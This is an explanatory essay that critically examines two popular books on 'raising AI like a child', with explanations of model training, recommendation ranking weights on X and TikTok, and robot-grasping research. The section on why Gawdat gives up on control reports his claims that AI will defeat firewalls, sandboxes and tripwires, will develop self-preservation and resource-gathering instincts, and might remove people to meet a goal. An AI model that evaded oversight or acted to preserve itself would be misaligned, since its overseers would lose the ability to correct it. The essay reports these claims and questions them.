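# Popular Books That Ask the Public to Raise AI Like a Child

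## The two books and how AI systems learn

Mo Gawdat's *Scary Smart* (2021) and De Kai's *Raising AI* (2025) are books about artificial intelligence for readers without technical training. Both rest on the claim that ordinary users' behaviour shapes AI systems as parents' behaviour shapes a child. If that is right, people have reason to click, post and chat online as they would in front of a son or daughter. Whether it is right depends on how these systems learn and which parts of that learning the public can influence.

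Gawdat studied civil engineering in Egypt and worked for IBM, Microsoft and Google, as he told Hugo Rifkind of *The Times* in 2021. He spent five years at Google X, the company's laboratory for experimental projects, where he was chief business officer and saw AI research up close from the commercial side. He had already written a bestseller on happiness when Pan Macmillan published *Scary Smart* on 30 September 2021. In a passage that Pan Macmillan uses to advertise the book, Gawdat addresses "you", the reader, rather than engineers and policy makers, as the only one who can fix the problem.

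De Kai, who publishes research as Dekai Wu, is a computer scientist specialising in machine translation. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley and joined the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) in 1992, according to his HKUST staff profile, *Dekai Wu*. He also holds a post at Berkeley's International Computer Science Institute, and in 2019 he sat on Google's AI ethics council, which the company dissolved in under two weeks. MIT Press published *Raising AI* on 3 June 2025, according to Kirkus Reviews, and The Bookseller lists another edition for June 2026. Penguin Random House recommends the book to general readers as well as "thought leaders, scientists, parents, and goofballs".

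### From rules to examples

De Kai's own field, machine translation, went through the change that makes it possible to compare AI to children. Early translation programs followed rules that people wrote by hand. Franz Och, who led the work on Google's translation system, explained in Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) that programmers wrote dictionaries, then rules for choosing among several meanings, then more rules for word order and endings. Human language has too many ambiguities, and the rules never covered them all.

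The alternative was to give the computer examples and let it work out the patterns. According to HKUST, the translation service that De Kai put on the web in 1995 learned to translate between Chinese and English from years of bilingual transcripts of Hong Kong's Legislative Council. Google did something similar with far more text. In *Statistical machine translation live*, Och (2006) reported feeding the computer billions of words, partly from ordinary text in the target language and partly from texts paired with human translations. Such examples are called training data. The council's translators were presumably just doing their jobs, but a machine learned from their work anyway, and the parenting claim builds on this fact.

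It is less clear how much De Kai in particular influenced Google's translator. In the preface to *Raising AI* (2025) he writes that his research "spawned" the translators of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, and the book's publicity repeats the word. HKUST more cautiously calls his 1995 service "a predecessor" of Google Translate. Och gave Xconomy a different account, in which the pioneers of the statistical method came out of speech recognition research in the 1990s, and Google hired him in 2004 after his software did well in contests sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. His 2006 announcement does not mention De Kai, but it is short and may simply have left out earlier influences. HKUST's 2011 notice also credits De Kai with a formal grammar that it says underlay most leading translation systems at the time. "Predecessor" looks like a safe description, while the stronger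 claim that his research "spawned" Google's translator comes from De Kai and his publisher.

### What a weight is and what moves it

A system that learns from examples is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights determine what the system does with any input, and training consists of changing them.

A toy model shows how. Suppose that it knows one opening, "My neighbour is", and two possible next words, "kind" and "rude", with one weight for each. Both weights start at zero. To get probabilities, the model raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each weight and divides each result by the total, so that equal weights give each word 50%. Now the training data supplies the sentence "My neighbour is rude". The training program compares the prediction with the word that actually came and applies a simple correction:

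new weight = old weight + step size × (target − predicted probability)

The target is 1 for the word that appeared in the text and 0 for the other. With a step size of 1, the weight for "rude" rises by 0.5 and the weight for "kind" falls by 0.5, so the model gives "rude" a probability of 73%. A second example of a rude neighbour moves each weight by another 0.27 and raises the probability to 82%, without a programmer writing a rule that neighbours are rude.

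A model can also be trained on a score when there is no correct answer to copy. Suppose the same model finishes the sentence by itself and writes "kind", which it still does about 18% of the time. A reviewer likes the answer and gives it +1. The program makes the same sort of correction as before, with "kind" as the target, and multiplies that correction by the score. This raises the probability of "kind" to 53%, while a score of −1 would have lowered it to 4%. Developers call such a score a reward signal. In this example a single +1 outweighs two sentences of complaint, partly because "kind" was an unlikely answer and unlikely answers produce big corrections.

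The toy example is misleading in one respect, because a real model has billions of weights or more, none of them reserved for the word "rude", and each helps predict all sorts of text. Developers use a tiny step size, so training on one sentence changes a great many weights very slightly, and the next million sentences may reverse those changes. The changes that last come mostly from things many people wrote in much the same way, or from text the developer chose to repeat.

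The score also doesn't have to come from a person. Gawdat told Rifkind that he began to think of AI systems as children while watching a group of robot arms at Google X. The arms fumbled with toys for weeks until one of them picked up a yellow ball, and a few days later, he said, they could pick up anything. But a robot arm can learn to grasp from whether the toy stays in its grip, and how the people nearby treat one another makes no difference to that. Gawdat's next thought, that the machines are "observing us", would apply only to a different kind of system, one trained on a record of human conduct.

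### Two kinds of system that learn from the public

Two such systems matter here, and readers of popular books on AI can easily run them together.

A recommendation system is software that predicts how a user will react to posts, videos or products and ranks them accordingly. It learns from a log of what people did when the company showed them something, such as clicking, scrolling past or watching to the end. From this log, it learns to estimate how likely a given person is to have each reaction to a given item. The company then combines the estimates using a formula it chooses, called the engagement objective.

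The formula strongly affects which posts a user sees first. Suppose that post A has a 30% chance of a click from a certain user and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 10% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a reply. If the company counts a click as 1 point and a reply as 10, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.6, so the user sees B first. If it counts a reply as 1 point, A scores 0.31 and B scores 0.15, so the user sees A first. The order changes because the company changed the points for a reply, even though the user's behavior and the predictions stayed the same.

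A language model is trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in existing writing, and the correct answer is what the author wrote. When a chatbot replies, its language model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

In Penguin Random House's copy for *Raising AI*, "your YouTube AI, your Reddit AI, your Instagram AI" watch users and learn "to imitate your behavior". Imitation is a fair word for what a language model learns, since training adjusts its weights to better predict what people wrote, but it doesn't describe well how YouTube's or Instagram's systems learn to choose what appears there. If someone lingers over a video of two strangers insulting each other, the system gets evidence that such videos hold attention and recommends more of them, but it doesn't learn to insult people. So even a polite user can "set a bad example" to a recommendation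 system just by watching quarrels, with much the same effect as a rude user who watches them.

### Before release and after

Developers build a chatbot's language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model predicts the next word throughout a very large body of text, and the training program repeatedly corrects its predictions. The model absorbs a great deal of grammar, fact and opinion this way, but it has no settled character. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in print. The model also picks up many human habits at this stage. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, says in its document on Claude's intended character that it expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given the role of human text in its training.

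Post-training is the second stage, in which the developer turns the predictor into an assistant. The developer typically starts with written examples of good replies, called demonstrations, and then uses reward signals, which score the model's own replies. The scores may come from people who compare two answers, from another model that applies written principles, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Who does the scoring matters a good deal for the parenting claim. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from 2023, contrasts a model whose values emerge implicitly from large-scale human feedback with one whose developer writes the values down and trains towards them. Under the first method, the raters are something like unwitting parents, though they may be contractors rather than the public. Raters have much less say under the second method.

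heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, describes improvements in capability as coming increasingly from post-training. It also seems to take surprisingly little material to change how a model behaves. Anthropic's alignment researchers (alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend) trained Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advises someone facing an ethical dilemma. In a separate test, where the model acted on its own with software tools, its rate of harmful conduct fell to zero. The researchers also trained it on documents that resembled pretraining text, including stories about AIs behaving admirably. These helped too, and the benefit survived later training on reward signals. Anthropic was testing its own models on its own measure, so the zero should be treated with some caution.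 The developer's own language model wrote the stories, so no member of the public had to behave well to produce them.

Everyday intuition about learning is most misleading after the developer releases the model, because the weights normally stay fixed while a person chats with it. Only the context changes. The context is the text the model can see while answering, including the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and any document the user has pasted in. If a user tells a chatbot that they are vegetarian, it will suggest lentils for the rest of the conversation, but it won't have that fact in a new conversation unless the product has saved a note. Products that save notes, under names such as "memory", usually just place them in the context of later chats. Shouting at a chatbot may well alter its next reply, but it doesn't change the weights unless the company keeps the conversation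 and uses it in a later round of training.

This distinction is somewhat less clear in recommendation systems. A user's recent activity is part of the input, so a feed can change within minutes without any change to the weights. Companies also tend to retrain these systems often on recent logs, so a user who sees the feed change can't tell whether new input or retraining caused it.

### Three routes from a person to a model

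According to the South China Morning Post's *AI scientist De Kai offers a new vision for 'parenting' AI*, *Raising AI* argues that AI learns "by absorbing everything we do and say online". That is too broad, because no single system receives all of it. A member of the public can affect a model in three ways, each with a different effect.

One way people influence AI systems is by reacting to recommended items, such as by clicking, watching, replying or skipping. In *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, Gawdat says he clicked a few times on videos of women doing squats or showing off their figures. Soon his "entire feed" consisted of them, crowding out the scientific and spiritual material he wanted. His clicks went to the platform's recommendation system, which is different from a chatbot's language model.

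Another route is publishing writing that developers collect for pretraining. This route best fits De Kai's remark in the preface to *Raising AI* that "we are the training data", and several companies can collect the same person's words without the writer knowing. But on the book's copyright page, MIT Press forbids anyone to use any part of it to train artificial intelligence systems.

The remaining route is to talk to a chatbot and rate its replies, for instance with the thumbs-up button. This is the closest a user comes to acting like the parent in the two books, approving of one answer and disapproving of another. The conversation and the rating go to the company that runs the chatbot, and they change a later model only if the company decides to train on them.

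## What Gawdat and De Kai argue

The public has some influence over AI systems through clicks, public writing and chats, and Gawdat and De Kai both conclude that people should use it as good parents would. Gawdat expects machines to become vastly more intelligent than people within a few decades, and wants them to be fond of people when that happens. De Kai worries more about the feeds, search engines and chatbots that people already use, which he thinks are turning people against one another.

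### An infant with superpowers

In the introduction to his 2021 book from Pan Macmillan, Gawdat imagines himself as a frail old man in 2055, sitting with the reader at a campfire in the middle of nowhere. He won't reveal until the end of the book whether they are hiding from machines or enjoying the free time that machines have given them. He says the reader's actions over the next ten years will determine which.

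Gawdat then tells the story of Superman, who lands on Earth as a child with extraordinary powers. A kind couple, Jonathan and Martha Kent, teach him to use those powers for other people's good. If a greedy and aggressive couple had found him, he would probably have become a villain. Gawdat says such a child has now arrived in the form of AI, and that its conduct as an adult depends on the values it picks up while young.

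Intelligence matters this much to Gawdat because he thinks the most intelligent beings end up governing their world. In *La inteligencia que asusta*, the Spanish edition of his book, he points out that humans can put apes in cages for entertainment. He adds that humans can't remember everything they need to know and can pass it on only as fast as they can talk or write, while machines share what they learn almost at once. When a human driver has an accident, he says, only that driver learns from it, but a self-driving car's mistake teaches every other self-driving car, including those not yet built.

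His rule about who governs seems to fit species better than individuals, since the cleverest people don't usually run countries. Whether it applies to AI therefore depends largely on whether future systems will be more like a rival species or a very able workforce. Gawdat, who compares AI to an alien infant, clearly expects them to be more like a species.

### Nine predictions

Gawdat summarizes his argument as "3 × 3 leads to 3 + 3." The 3 × 3 stands for nine predictions: three inevitable events, three instincts and three qualities that machines will share with people. The 3 + 3 stands for three pivotal facts and three things readers should do.

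The inevitable events are that AI will come, that it will become more intelligent than people, and that mistakes will happen that could cause suffering. Gawdat thinks competition makes AI impossible to stop. In an interview with the website Thought Economics, he described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by going ahead whatever the other side does. If China builds AI, the United States has to build it too, and the same goes for Facebook and Google. He said that under a treaty against AI, drug cartels would develop it instead, and could kidnap a few scientists to do so.

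This is a serious argument, but it shows that stopping is difficult, not impossible, since states with similar incentives have agreed to limit nuclear and chemical weapons. Gawdat would presumably reply that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, doesn't require uranium. He told Thought Economics that hundreds of thousands of youngsters were already playing with AI tools in garages. But the most powerful models need data centres.

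Gawdat cites predictions that machines will be smarter than people by 2029 and a billion times smarter than the smartest person by 2049, when a person would compare with a machine as a housefly does with Einstein. No agreed unit exists for measuring a billionfold difference in intelligence, and Gawdat told Thought Economics that "we don't really know what intelligence is". His argument doesn't depend on the figure, though, since it requires only that machines become too clever for people to correct.

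The mistakes Gawdat has in mind don't require a malicious machine. According to Shortform, a company that sells book summaries, he expects people to struggle to put what they want into terms a computer can follow, and the machine to pursue its task regardless of the consequences. In his own example, a machine told to solve global warming might restrict people's wasteful way of life, or get rid of the people, since they are the cause.

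Gawdat says machines will have instincts to preserve themselves, gather resources compulsively and be creative, because all intelligent beings have them. But all the intelligent beings anyone has met so far are products of evolution, which favours animals that stay alive and find food. Machines did not evolve, so the prediction needs another reason. One possible reason is that a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it stays switched on and has more resources.

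The qualities are consciousness, emotion and morality, and Gawdat often relies on broad definitions of them. He argues that programmers train machines with reward and punishment, which amount to greed and fear, and that we may as well call this emotion. By this standard, a model with a two-word vocabulary has an emotion as soon as a reviewer's score of +1 makes it more likely to output "kind". He defines consciousness just as broadly. When he asked Rifkind whether a pebble was conscious, Rifkind guessed that it wasn't, and Gawdat told him that it was "conscious of gravity". Rifkind objects in his article that a pebble falls without knowing that it is falling.

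Gawdat could drop his claims that machines will have consciousness and emotions and still make his warning, because a machine that merely behaved as if it wanted resources would be just as dangerous. His claim that they will have morals is harder to drop, because if machines won't have values of their own, a parent has nothing to instil.

### Why Gawdat gives up on control

People have proposed controlling AI with laws, firewalls, limits on its power supply and computers cut off from the outside world. Gawdat calls these proposals well meant and even impressive, but he thinks they will fail because the cleverest hacker in the room always finds a way round such obstacles, and that hacker will soon be a machine. In the Thought Economics interview he added a different reason, claiming that no AI developer uses the well-known safeguards, such as sealing a system off, testing it in a simulated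 world or fitting tripwires that detect misbehaviour. He blamed capitalism for this.

These two reasons call for different remedies, because a law might make companies use safeguards they now neglect, but neither a careful company nor a strict government can help if safeguards don't work on a superior mind. Gawdat doesn't expect much from lawmakers either. He imagines a regulator taking five years to notice a development in AI, ten more to hold meetings about it and a hundred to act, while a future machine running on a quantum computer might need a microsecond to learn what takes a child years. The microsecond is speculation, since quantum computers speed up only certain kinds of calculation and nobody has shown that training an AI system is among them. His claim that laws tend to arrive late is better supported.

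Because Gawdat thinks AI can't be controlled, he proposes raising it like a child. He told Thought Economics that AI is a sentient being that "needs to be appealed to rather than controlled". He borrowed the problem from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who reportedly said that there is no way to make sure machines have people's best interests in mind. Gawdat uses the climate again to show why it matters whether a machine cares about people. In his example, a machine that doesn't care will conclude that people are the problem and remove them, while one that does will conclude that "Mummy and Daddy" are the problem but, because it loves them, will look for a way to let them live without burning fuel.

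Gawdat argues by elimination. Rifkind asked him why billions of people should be easier to change than the few thousand who run AI companies, advertisers and armies. "It's not," Gawdat said. "But it is the only way." His conclusion is therefore only as strong as his case against every alternative. Anyone who thinks that regulation or technical safeguards have even a modest chance of working has a reason to put effort there as well.

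### Data instead of code

Gawdat's hope depends on how machines learn. He writes that early computers were the stupidest beings in the world because they did exactly what programmers told them to do. Even the Google search engine of 1998 followed fixed instructions. He contrasts these with the system that decides where Google stores each YouTube video. If an Arabic speaker in California makes a video and people in the Middle East watch it 100 million times, the system can move it to a server in Dubai and save 100 million trips across the internet. It makes such choices for an enormous number of videos, measures the results and adjusts its own method without human approval.

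Gawdat concludes from this that the data people feed into machines, rather than the code, now determines what the machines decide, and most of the book depends on this claim. He argues that developers have therefore lost full control and that the future is in his and his reader's hands. He gives some examples of systems that turned nasty on nasty input, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay. He also imagines Watson, the IBM computer that read four million documents to win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, reading the record of the twentieth century with a different aim. He writes that it would notice war, quarrels on Facebook and retouched selfies, and conclude that humans prefer these things.

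The YouTube example doesn't quite support Gawdat. He says himself that an algorithm "motivates" the system to keep the cost of moving data low. The viewers supply the numbers, but Google built the system to save that money. If every viewer became kinder tomorrow but watched the same videos, the system would store them in the same places. Gawdat also imagines that it might one day detect Western viewers' hatred of Middle Eastern content and stop serving poorer countries to save money. The public's bad conduct would then be teaching a machine something bad, but he presents this as a possibility, and the machine would still be saving Google money. The Watson example has a different weakness. The record of the twentieth century also contains many people condemning war, so a machine that learned human preferences from it could just as well learn that people hate war.

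### Welcoming, teaching and loving the machines

The three things Gawdat asks of readers amount to welcoming AI for good purposes, teaching it what people value, and loving it.

Gawdat complained to Rifkind that people use AI mainly for selling, gambling, spying and killing, which he compared to giving such jobs to an innocent child. He wants readers to object to these uses and to welcome others, such as self-driving cars and translation. He has little faith in votes and petitions, so he wants people to use their actions and their money, and he advises them not to click on recommended content or advertisements. If enough people do this, he argues, AI developers will try to profit from the demand for good AI. That may be true, but the public would be influencing developers as customers influence any manufacturer, and the AI would not be learning from anyone's example. Gawdat says the decisive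 change will come later, when AI understands that doing good is how to win people's attention.

Gawdat acknowledges the difficulty of deciding whose values to teach AI. He told Thought Economics that he failed to find answers for his chapter on ethics and turned it into a chapter of questions. He pointed out that some people honour killing for one's country, while some Buddhists won't kill a fly. He thinks people have only ever agreed that they want to be happy, want those they care about to be happy, and want to love and be loved, so he wants machines to see these shared desires. According to Shortform, he asks readers to care for one another visibly, online and offline, so that the text and images developers use to train AI show a kinder world.

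Gawdat's list of values is short, which may be an advantage, because few people would object to anything on it. But it leaves most hard cases open, including his own example of a self-driving car that must hit either a girl or an old woman, since both presumably want to be happy. He replies that parents don't give children the answer to every situation either, and that AI will find the right answers by itself.

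On love, the practical advice in Shortform's summary is as modest as saying "please" and "thank you" to a chatbot. Gawdat told Rifkind that he feels "true, parently love" for AI, having learned from his son and daughter that parents set rules but don't make their love depend on them. He expects machines to return the affection, and this part of his argument requires them to have emotions. A machine treated with courtesy might imitate it without feeling anything, but gratitude that lasts into adulthood, when the machine no longer needs its parents, would take more than imitation.

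### The yellow ball

Gawdat traces his change of mind to a robot arm at Google X picking up a yellow ball. He told Rifkind that the arm showed the ball to the camera, that every arm could do it the next day, and that two days after that they could pick up anything. In the version he gave AI Magazine (2023), he took the first success for a fluke and joked that millions of dollars had paid for the lifting of a single ball, until he found the next day that all the grippers could do it. The first success had reminded him of his son Ali fitting his first puzzle piece. He told the magazine that the arm "had figured out the solution on its own", which he took for an expression of sentience, and that this was why he left Google X.

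Google researchers described an experiment of this kind in detail in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016). Over two months, they used between 6 and 14 robotic arms at a time and collected about 800,000 attempts to pick up household and office objects. The arms began by moving at random, and 10% to 30% of those random attempts succeeded. A neural network, which is a system of adjustable weights, learned to predict whether a given movement would end with an object in the gripper, using pictures from a camera mounted over each arm's shoulder. As an arm approached an object, the system compared a batch of possible movements and chose the one with the best predicted chance, repeating this two to five times a second.

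The system checked automatically whether each attempt had succeeded. It counted an attempt as a success if the fingers had stopped more than a centimetre apart, since something must then be between them. This test missed thin objects, so the arm also dropped whatever it might be holding, and the system compared pictures of the bin from before and after the drop. People only changed the objects in the bins and switched the system on.

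Progress was also more gradual than in Gawdat's story. Levine and colleagues trained versions of the network on roughly the first eighth, quarter and half of their data, then tested how often each failed over 30 attempts at emptying a bin of unfamiliar objects.

| Share of the data used in training | Attempts that failed |
|---|---|
| About 12% | 47.5% |
| 25% | 36.7% |
| 50% | 25.0% |
| 100% | 17.5% |

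Even the best version still failed about one time in six, so it could not pick up "anything at all". The study does explain one detail in the story, though. The arms shared a single network, which the researchers updated four times. Each update could have improved every arm at once, so someone walking past might well have seen them all improve overnight.

Gawdat may have been watching a different experiment. X, as Google X later called itself, wrote that it was working with the Google Brain research team to teach robots from their shared experience and from human demonstration, so some robot arms in that building may have learned from people. But a robot that learns a movement from someone's demonstration doesn't learn from it how that person treats colleagues or strangers.

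Gawdat draws two lessons from the story that don't fit together. He told AI Magazine that the arm had taught itself, and he told Rifkind that the arms were children "observing us". Levine and colleagues support only the first. Their arms discovered, without being shown, that a sponge is best gripped by pushing one finger into the middle. Gawdat's introduction has the same problem in a passage about a child with a shape-sorting toy. He writes that adults can at most sit by and cheer, that their reactions form the child's intelligence, and that the child works out the toy by trial and error alone. If the child does work it out alone, it isn't learning from the adults' example.

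### From nature to nurture

De Kai also starts from the shift from rules to examples, but he makes more modest claims about where it leads. In *Why AI today is more toddler than Terminator*, De Kai (2025) argues that machine learning has moved AI "from nature to nurture", so its behaviour depends on how people bring it up. He describes modern AIs as brains that "learn by copying their elders and peers".

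He also answers an objection he says he often hears, that AI can never be like a human because brains deal in shades of grey while computers deal in zeros and ones. He replies that meteorologists simulate the weather on digital computers without making the weather digital, and that a computer can likewise run a learning system in which everything is a matter of degree. This answers the objection, but it doesn't make AI any more childlike, because a weather simulation also deals in degrees and doesn't need raising. The comparison with children depends entirely on the copying.

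Gawdat wants people to prepare for a machine that is still growing, whereas De Kai thinks AIs already shape much of daily life. They decide what people see in their feeds and search results, which he thinks makes them more influential than any human celebrity, and he considers it dangerous to keep thinking of them as machines under human control. The publisher's introduction to De Kai, in *An Excerpt from Raising AI*, estimates that 8 billion humans live with perhaps 800 billion AIs, and describes these artificial children as "tweens". The estimate of about a hundred AIs per person seems to include each person's YouTube or Instagram recommendations as a separate AI. In practice, a company usually trains one system on the behaviour of all its users and uses each person's history to choose what to show them, so "your YouTube AI" is more like a child you share with everybody else on YouTube.

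De Kai also describes the character of his AI tweens. In chapter 13 of *Raising AI*, he argues that if humans behaved like most recommendation systems, a diagnosis would mention attention-seeking and conformity. The systems seek attention by showing controversial items that provoke a reaction, and a video maker who worked for the far right learned to exploit this. They conform by showing people views like their own, which people are less likely to dismiss. De Kai blames the attention-seeking on companies rather than users, because companies train the systems to capture attention to make money from advertising and sales. This fits poorly with the idea that AI copies its parents, because the parents may not seek attention themselves.

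### What people don't see

De Kai thinks the greater danger is what the systems hide. People see perhaps 50 or 100 items a day out of billions or trillions, and software filters out the rest. De Kai calls any such software an algorithmic censor. He says he means the term neutrally, because no human could sort through the whole internet and people have to leave the job to software. That still stretches the word, since it would also make a newspaper editor or a librarian a censor. But he has a point whatever the software is called, because readers can check a false statement they come across but have nothing to check if they never see the relevant fact.

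De Kai uses the word "neginformation" for crucial context that algorithms have hidden from people. A person can repeat something true and still mislead if an algorithm has already hidden that context. De Kai thinks of chatbots mainly as summarisers, which build an answer from a tiny selection of their training data and leave out everything else. Because they write fluently, the gaps are harder to notice.

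De Kai likes to ask people what a search engine should do when someone searches for the claim that climate change is a Chinese hoax. Nearly everyone says it should include some results that disagree. When he asks how many, such as half or a fifth, people freeze. If he pushes them, their answers vary widely but form a bell curve. Many want to change their answer when the search is for flat-Earth claims or Holocaust denial. De Kai infers that a system should not use a fixed proportion, and should instead judge items by standards that he thinks most people agree on after some reflection. These include whether evidence supports a claim, whether it is logically consistent, whether it omits crucial context and what experts think.

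De Kai's evidence is informal, since he is reporting conversations rather than a survey. It also points to a difficulty for the comparison with parents. He says that people teach AI by example every day, through what they do and don't respond to. But the people who tell him they want balance may also click on whatever flatters them, an impulse he compares to a child in a candy store. If so, the system learns from their clicks rather than their considered opinions, and their better standards would have to reach it some other way.

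De Kai compares technology companies to schools that his artificial children attend, and argues that the public, as the parents, must take part in the parent-teacher association. He wants society to debate the standards, companies and regulators to apply them, and companies to publish the criteria their systems use to decide what to hide, even when they call these trade secrets. Gawdat expects very little from such measures. De Kai thinks they are necessary but not enough, because even under good rules the systems will keep guessing what each user wants, and users will keep teaching them what to guess.

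### Fear and empathy

In the preface to *Raising AI*, De Kai explains why he thinks the matter is urgent. People often ask him whether AI will destroy humanity, and he answers that humanity may destroy itself first. He argues that AI-driven media spread fear and hatred while AI puts dangerous weapons within reach of small groups. His example is the fleets of armed drones that fighters in Ukraine, Yemen, Sudan and Myanmar now build from 3D-printed and ordinary commercial parts, and he expects biological weapons to follow. He imagines someone firing one of these weapons out of fear. The danger he describes comes from people, so it would remain even if no AI ever developed a will of its own.

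He asks for four steps. First, people must admit what is happening. Second, each person must act as a guardian and role model for the AIs that mimic them. Third, society must face the difficult trade-offs and agree on guidelines for the systems that decide what people see. Fourth, AI must help human culture change much faster than it ever has, because the technology will keep advancing in the meantime. Only the second step is about individual good behaviour, and agreeing on the guidelines requires politics.

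De Kai's aim is empathy, by which he means deliberately trying to see things as someone from another group does. He distinguishes it from pity and from the reflex that makes people wince when someone else falls over. He says this sort of empathy is hard work, and that people struggling to feed their families may have little energy for it. So he wants AI to help, much as a phone helps people remember addresses. His own research has moved from translating languages to what he calls cultural translation, which would help people understand how another group frames an issue.

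This reverses the parenting comparison, since the child is now supposed to improve the parents. It also depends on De Kai's view that fear is the strongest human emotion, stronger than anger, which is stronger than hope and love. For this passage he cites a 2007 news item from Bath University about what motivates people who worry about their bodies to get fit, which is thin support for a ranking of human emotions. His practical proposal could stand without the ranking, because people might benefit from help in understanding their opponents even if fear were only one of several things that divide them.

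### The parenting claim in five steps

Without the superheroes and the tweens, the parenting claim becomes a chain of five steps:

1. AI systems learn from examples.
2. The public supplies the examples.
3. So the public's conduct forms the values of AI.
4. Those values will last once AI outgrows human control.
5. So ordinary readers matter more than developers.

Gawdat asserts all five. De Kai stresses the first three and adds that companies need rules.

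Many AI systems learn from examples, though Google's robot arms learned mostly from a measure of their own success. The public supplies the examples for a recommendation system, but it didn't for the arms. Both books are weakest in arguing that people who supply examples also form an AI's values, because someone else chooses which examples to use and what the system should aim for. The public may provide nearly all the material and still have little say in the result, as with the viewers whose clicks help Google decide where to store a video.

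The prediction that the values will last is about machines that don't exist yet, so nobody can test it directly. Gawdat supports it mainly by comparing AI to children, who often look after their parents if they were raised well. He also believes that great intelligence tends towards a love of life by itself, but the more that is true, the less it matters how people raise the machines.

Gawdat's conclusion about readers and developers depends on all the earlier steps in his argument, and also on developers having lost most of their influence. De Kai never commits himself to the claim that they have. He calls on parents because he thinks companies and regulators can't do the job alone, so evidence that developers have great power over their systems would refute Gawdat but strengthen De Kai's case for rules. And if no machine ever outgrew human control, De Kai could still object to what a feed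 leaves out.

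## What clicks and viewing teach recommendation systems

The parenting claim is easiest to test on recommendation systems. The public supplies the examples these systems learn from, and the social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code. Researchers can also set up two accounts with the same history and have one behave better than the other.

Such tests can check claims in both books. Gawdat tells readers how to treat a feed and says that if they all did this, "the machine would change". De Kai writes that people teach AIs "by example what to show or hide" every time they use YouTube, Instagram or Amazon.

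### From a reaction to a ranking

Each time a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts (about 1,700 on X) and predicts that user's reactions to each one. The engagement objective then combines the predictions into a score:

score = Σ weight × probability

The Σ means the system multiplies the probability of each kind of reaction by its weight and adds up the results to get a post's score. These weights are points the company assigns, not the weights inside a model. The system shows the posts in order of score and learns from a log of the user's reactions to them.

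Suppose the system predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking a calm post and a 1% chance of replying to it, compared with 4% and 5% for an angry post. The calm post ranks first, 0.11 to 0.09, if likes and replies count equally, but the angry post ranks first, 0.54 to 0.20, if a reply counts ten times as much as a like.

In this example, the angry post ranks higher once a reply counts for more than one and a half likes. Most companies don't publish their weights, but X has. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X's 2023 formula weighted a reply at 13.5 and a like at 0.5, a ratio of 27. The weights X published in August 2026 lowered the reply's weight to 5.

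| Weights | Like | Reply | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Replies favoured | 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| X, 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.695 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026), a guide for people who post for a living, lists more of the August weights: 20 for copying a link to a post, 5 for quoting it or sending it privately, 4 for following its author and 1 for reposting it. The weights apply to predictions for one viewer, so copying a link doesn't add 20 points to the post's score.

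Some weights are negative. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with the help of Anthropic's Claude, puts the August weight for pressing "Not interested" at −43.2. At that weight, a 0.4% chance that the user would press the button on the angry post is enough to lower its score to that of the calm one. Mick's thread from early December 2026, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, puts the penalty at −55.72 and the weight for a like at 0.708. He also describes a rule that removes reply points from posts that fish for replies, though he couldn't confirm that X had switched it on. Mick's readings are one person's and may be wrong in detail. If they are right, X changed the penalty four times in about four months, which didn't require any change in users' behavior.

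Outsiders can inspect only part of these systems. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the finished feed back through the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X had released by 2025. It found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, list or setting missing from the release. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, but X can override that number without telling anyone. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X's August 2026 release also included the weights. But according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X held back the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, because it feared that spammers would exploit them.

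Besides the weights, the company chooses how to combine the predictions. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking in a simulation, fitted it to tweets about the 2024 American election, and tested different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. They argue that the problem is adding the predictions together, because enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of replies. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the reactions to tweets from unreliable sources and 46.4% for reliable ones. In the simulation, holding a post back until the system predicted enough replies and quotes helped.

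Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought, since the person has to read something and write something. That may be too generous. In the example above, the angry post draws the replies, so their rule, which is meant to deal with unreliable sources, would probably let that post through and hold back the calm one.

### Skipping, searching and letting the adverts run

Gawdat resists tempting videos himself. He tells readers never to click on recommended content and wants them to search for what they need instead. He skips irrelevant adverts, but when one keeps coming back, he lets it run to use up the advertiser's budget and "confuse the AI".

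*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of skipping videos on TikTok, using automated accounts on simulated phones. An account first searched for a topic, such as cooking, and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. For the cooking account, 44.5% of the 200 videos were about cooking, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything.

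The researchers then replayed the account's viewing record to TikTok's servers under new names, creating several accounts with the same history. They made these copies behave differently over the next 200 videos.

| What the copies did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in their feed |
|---|---|
| Went on watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Gawdat is right that skipping works, but the button worked better. The accounts that pressed it had watched each cooking video first, yet their feeds ended up statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history. The button's advantage was less consistent in repeated runs, and skipping did just as well in five of the fifteen.

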